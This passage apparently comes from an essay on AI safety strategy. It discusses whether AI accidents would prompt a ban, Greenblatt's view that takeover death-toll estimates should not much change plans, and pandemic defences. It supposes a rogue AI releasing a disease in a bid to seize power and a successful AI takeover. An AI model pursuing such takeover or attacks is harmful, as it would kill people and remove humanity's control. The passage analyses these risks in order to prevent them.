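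An accident may not lead to a ban, although the Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships. Cappelen and his colleagues think a ban is more likely if AI clearly caused the accident and no simple fix would have prevented it. Publicizing near-accidents seems better than tolerating real ones, because a safety team can stop an attack on a city and still show the public what almost happened.

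### Whether death tolls should change the plan

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that people probably shouldn't act very differently if they expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of humanity instead of 90%, or if they think extinction is 10% likely after a takeover instead of 90%. Either way, humanity would lose control and the future would probably be much worse, so people would still have a strong reason to prevent the takeover.

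He accepts that some measures could save lives without preventing a takeover in the long run. For example, a rogue AI might release a disease in a failed attempt to seize power, and better protection against pandemics could limit the deaths even if another AI succeeded later. But his relatively hopeful estimates are only weak support for building shelters against a successful takeover. In his account, most of the survivors live because the AI is willing to spare them, and shelters wouldn't affect that.
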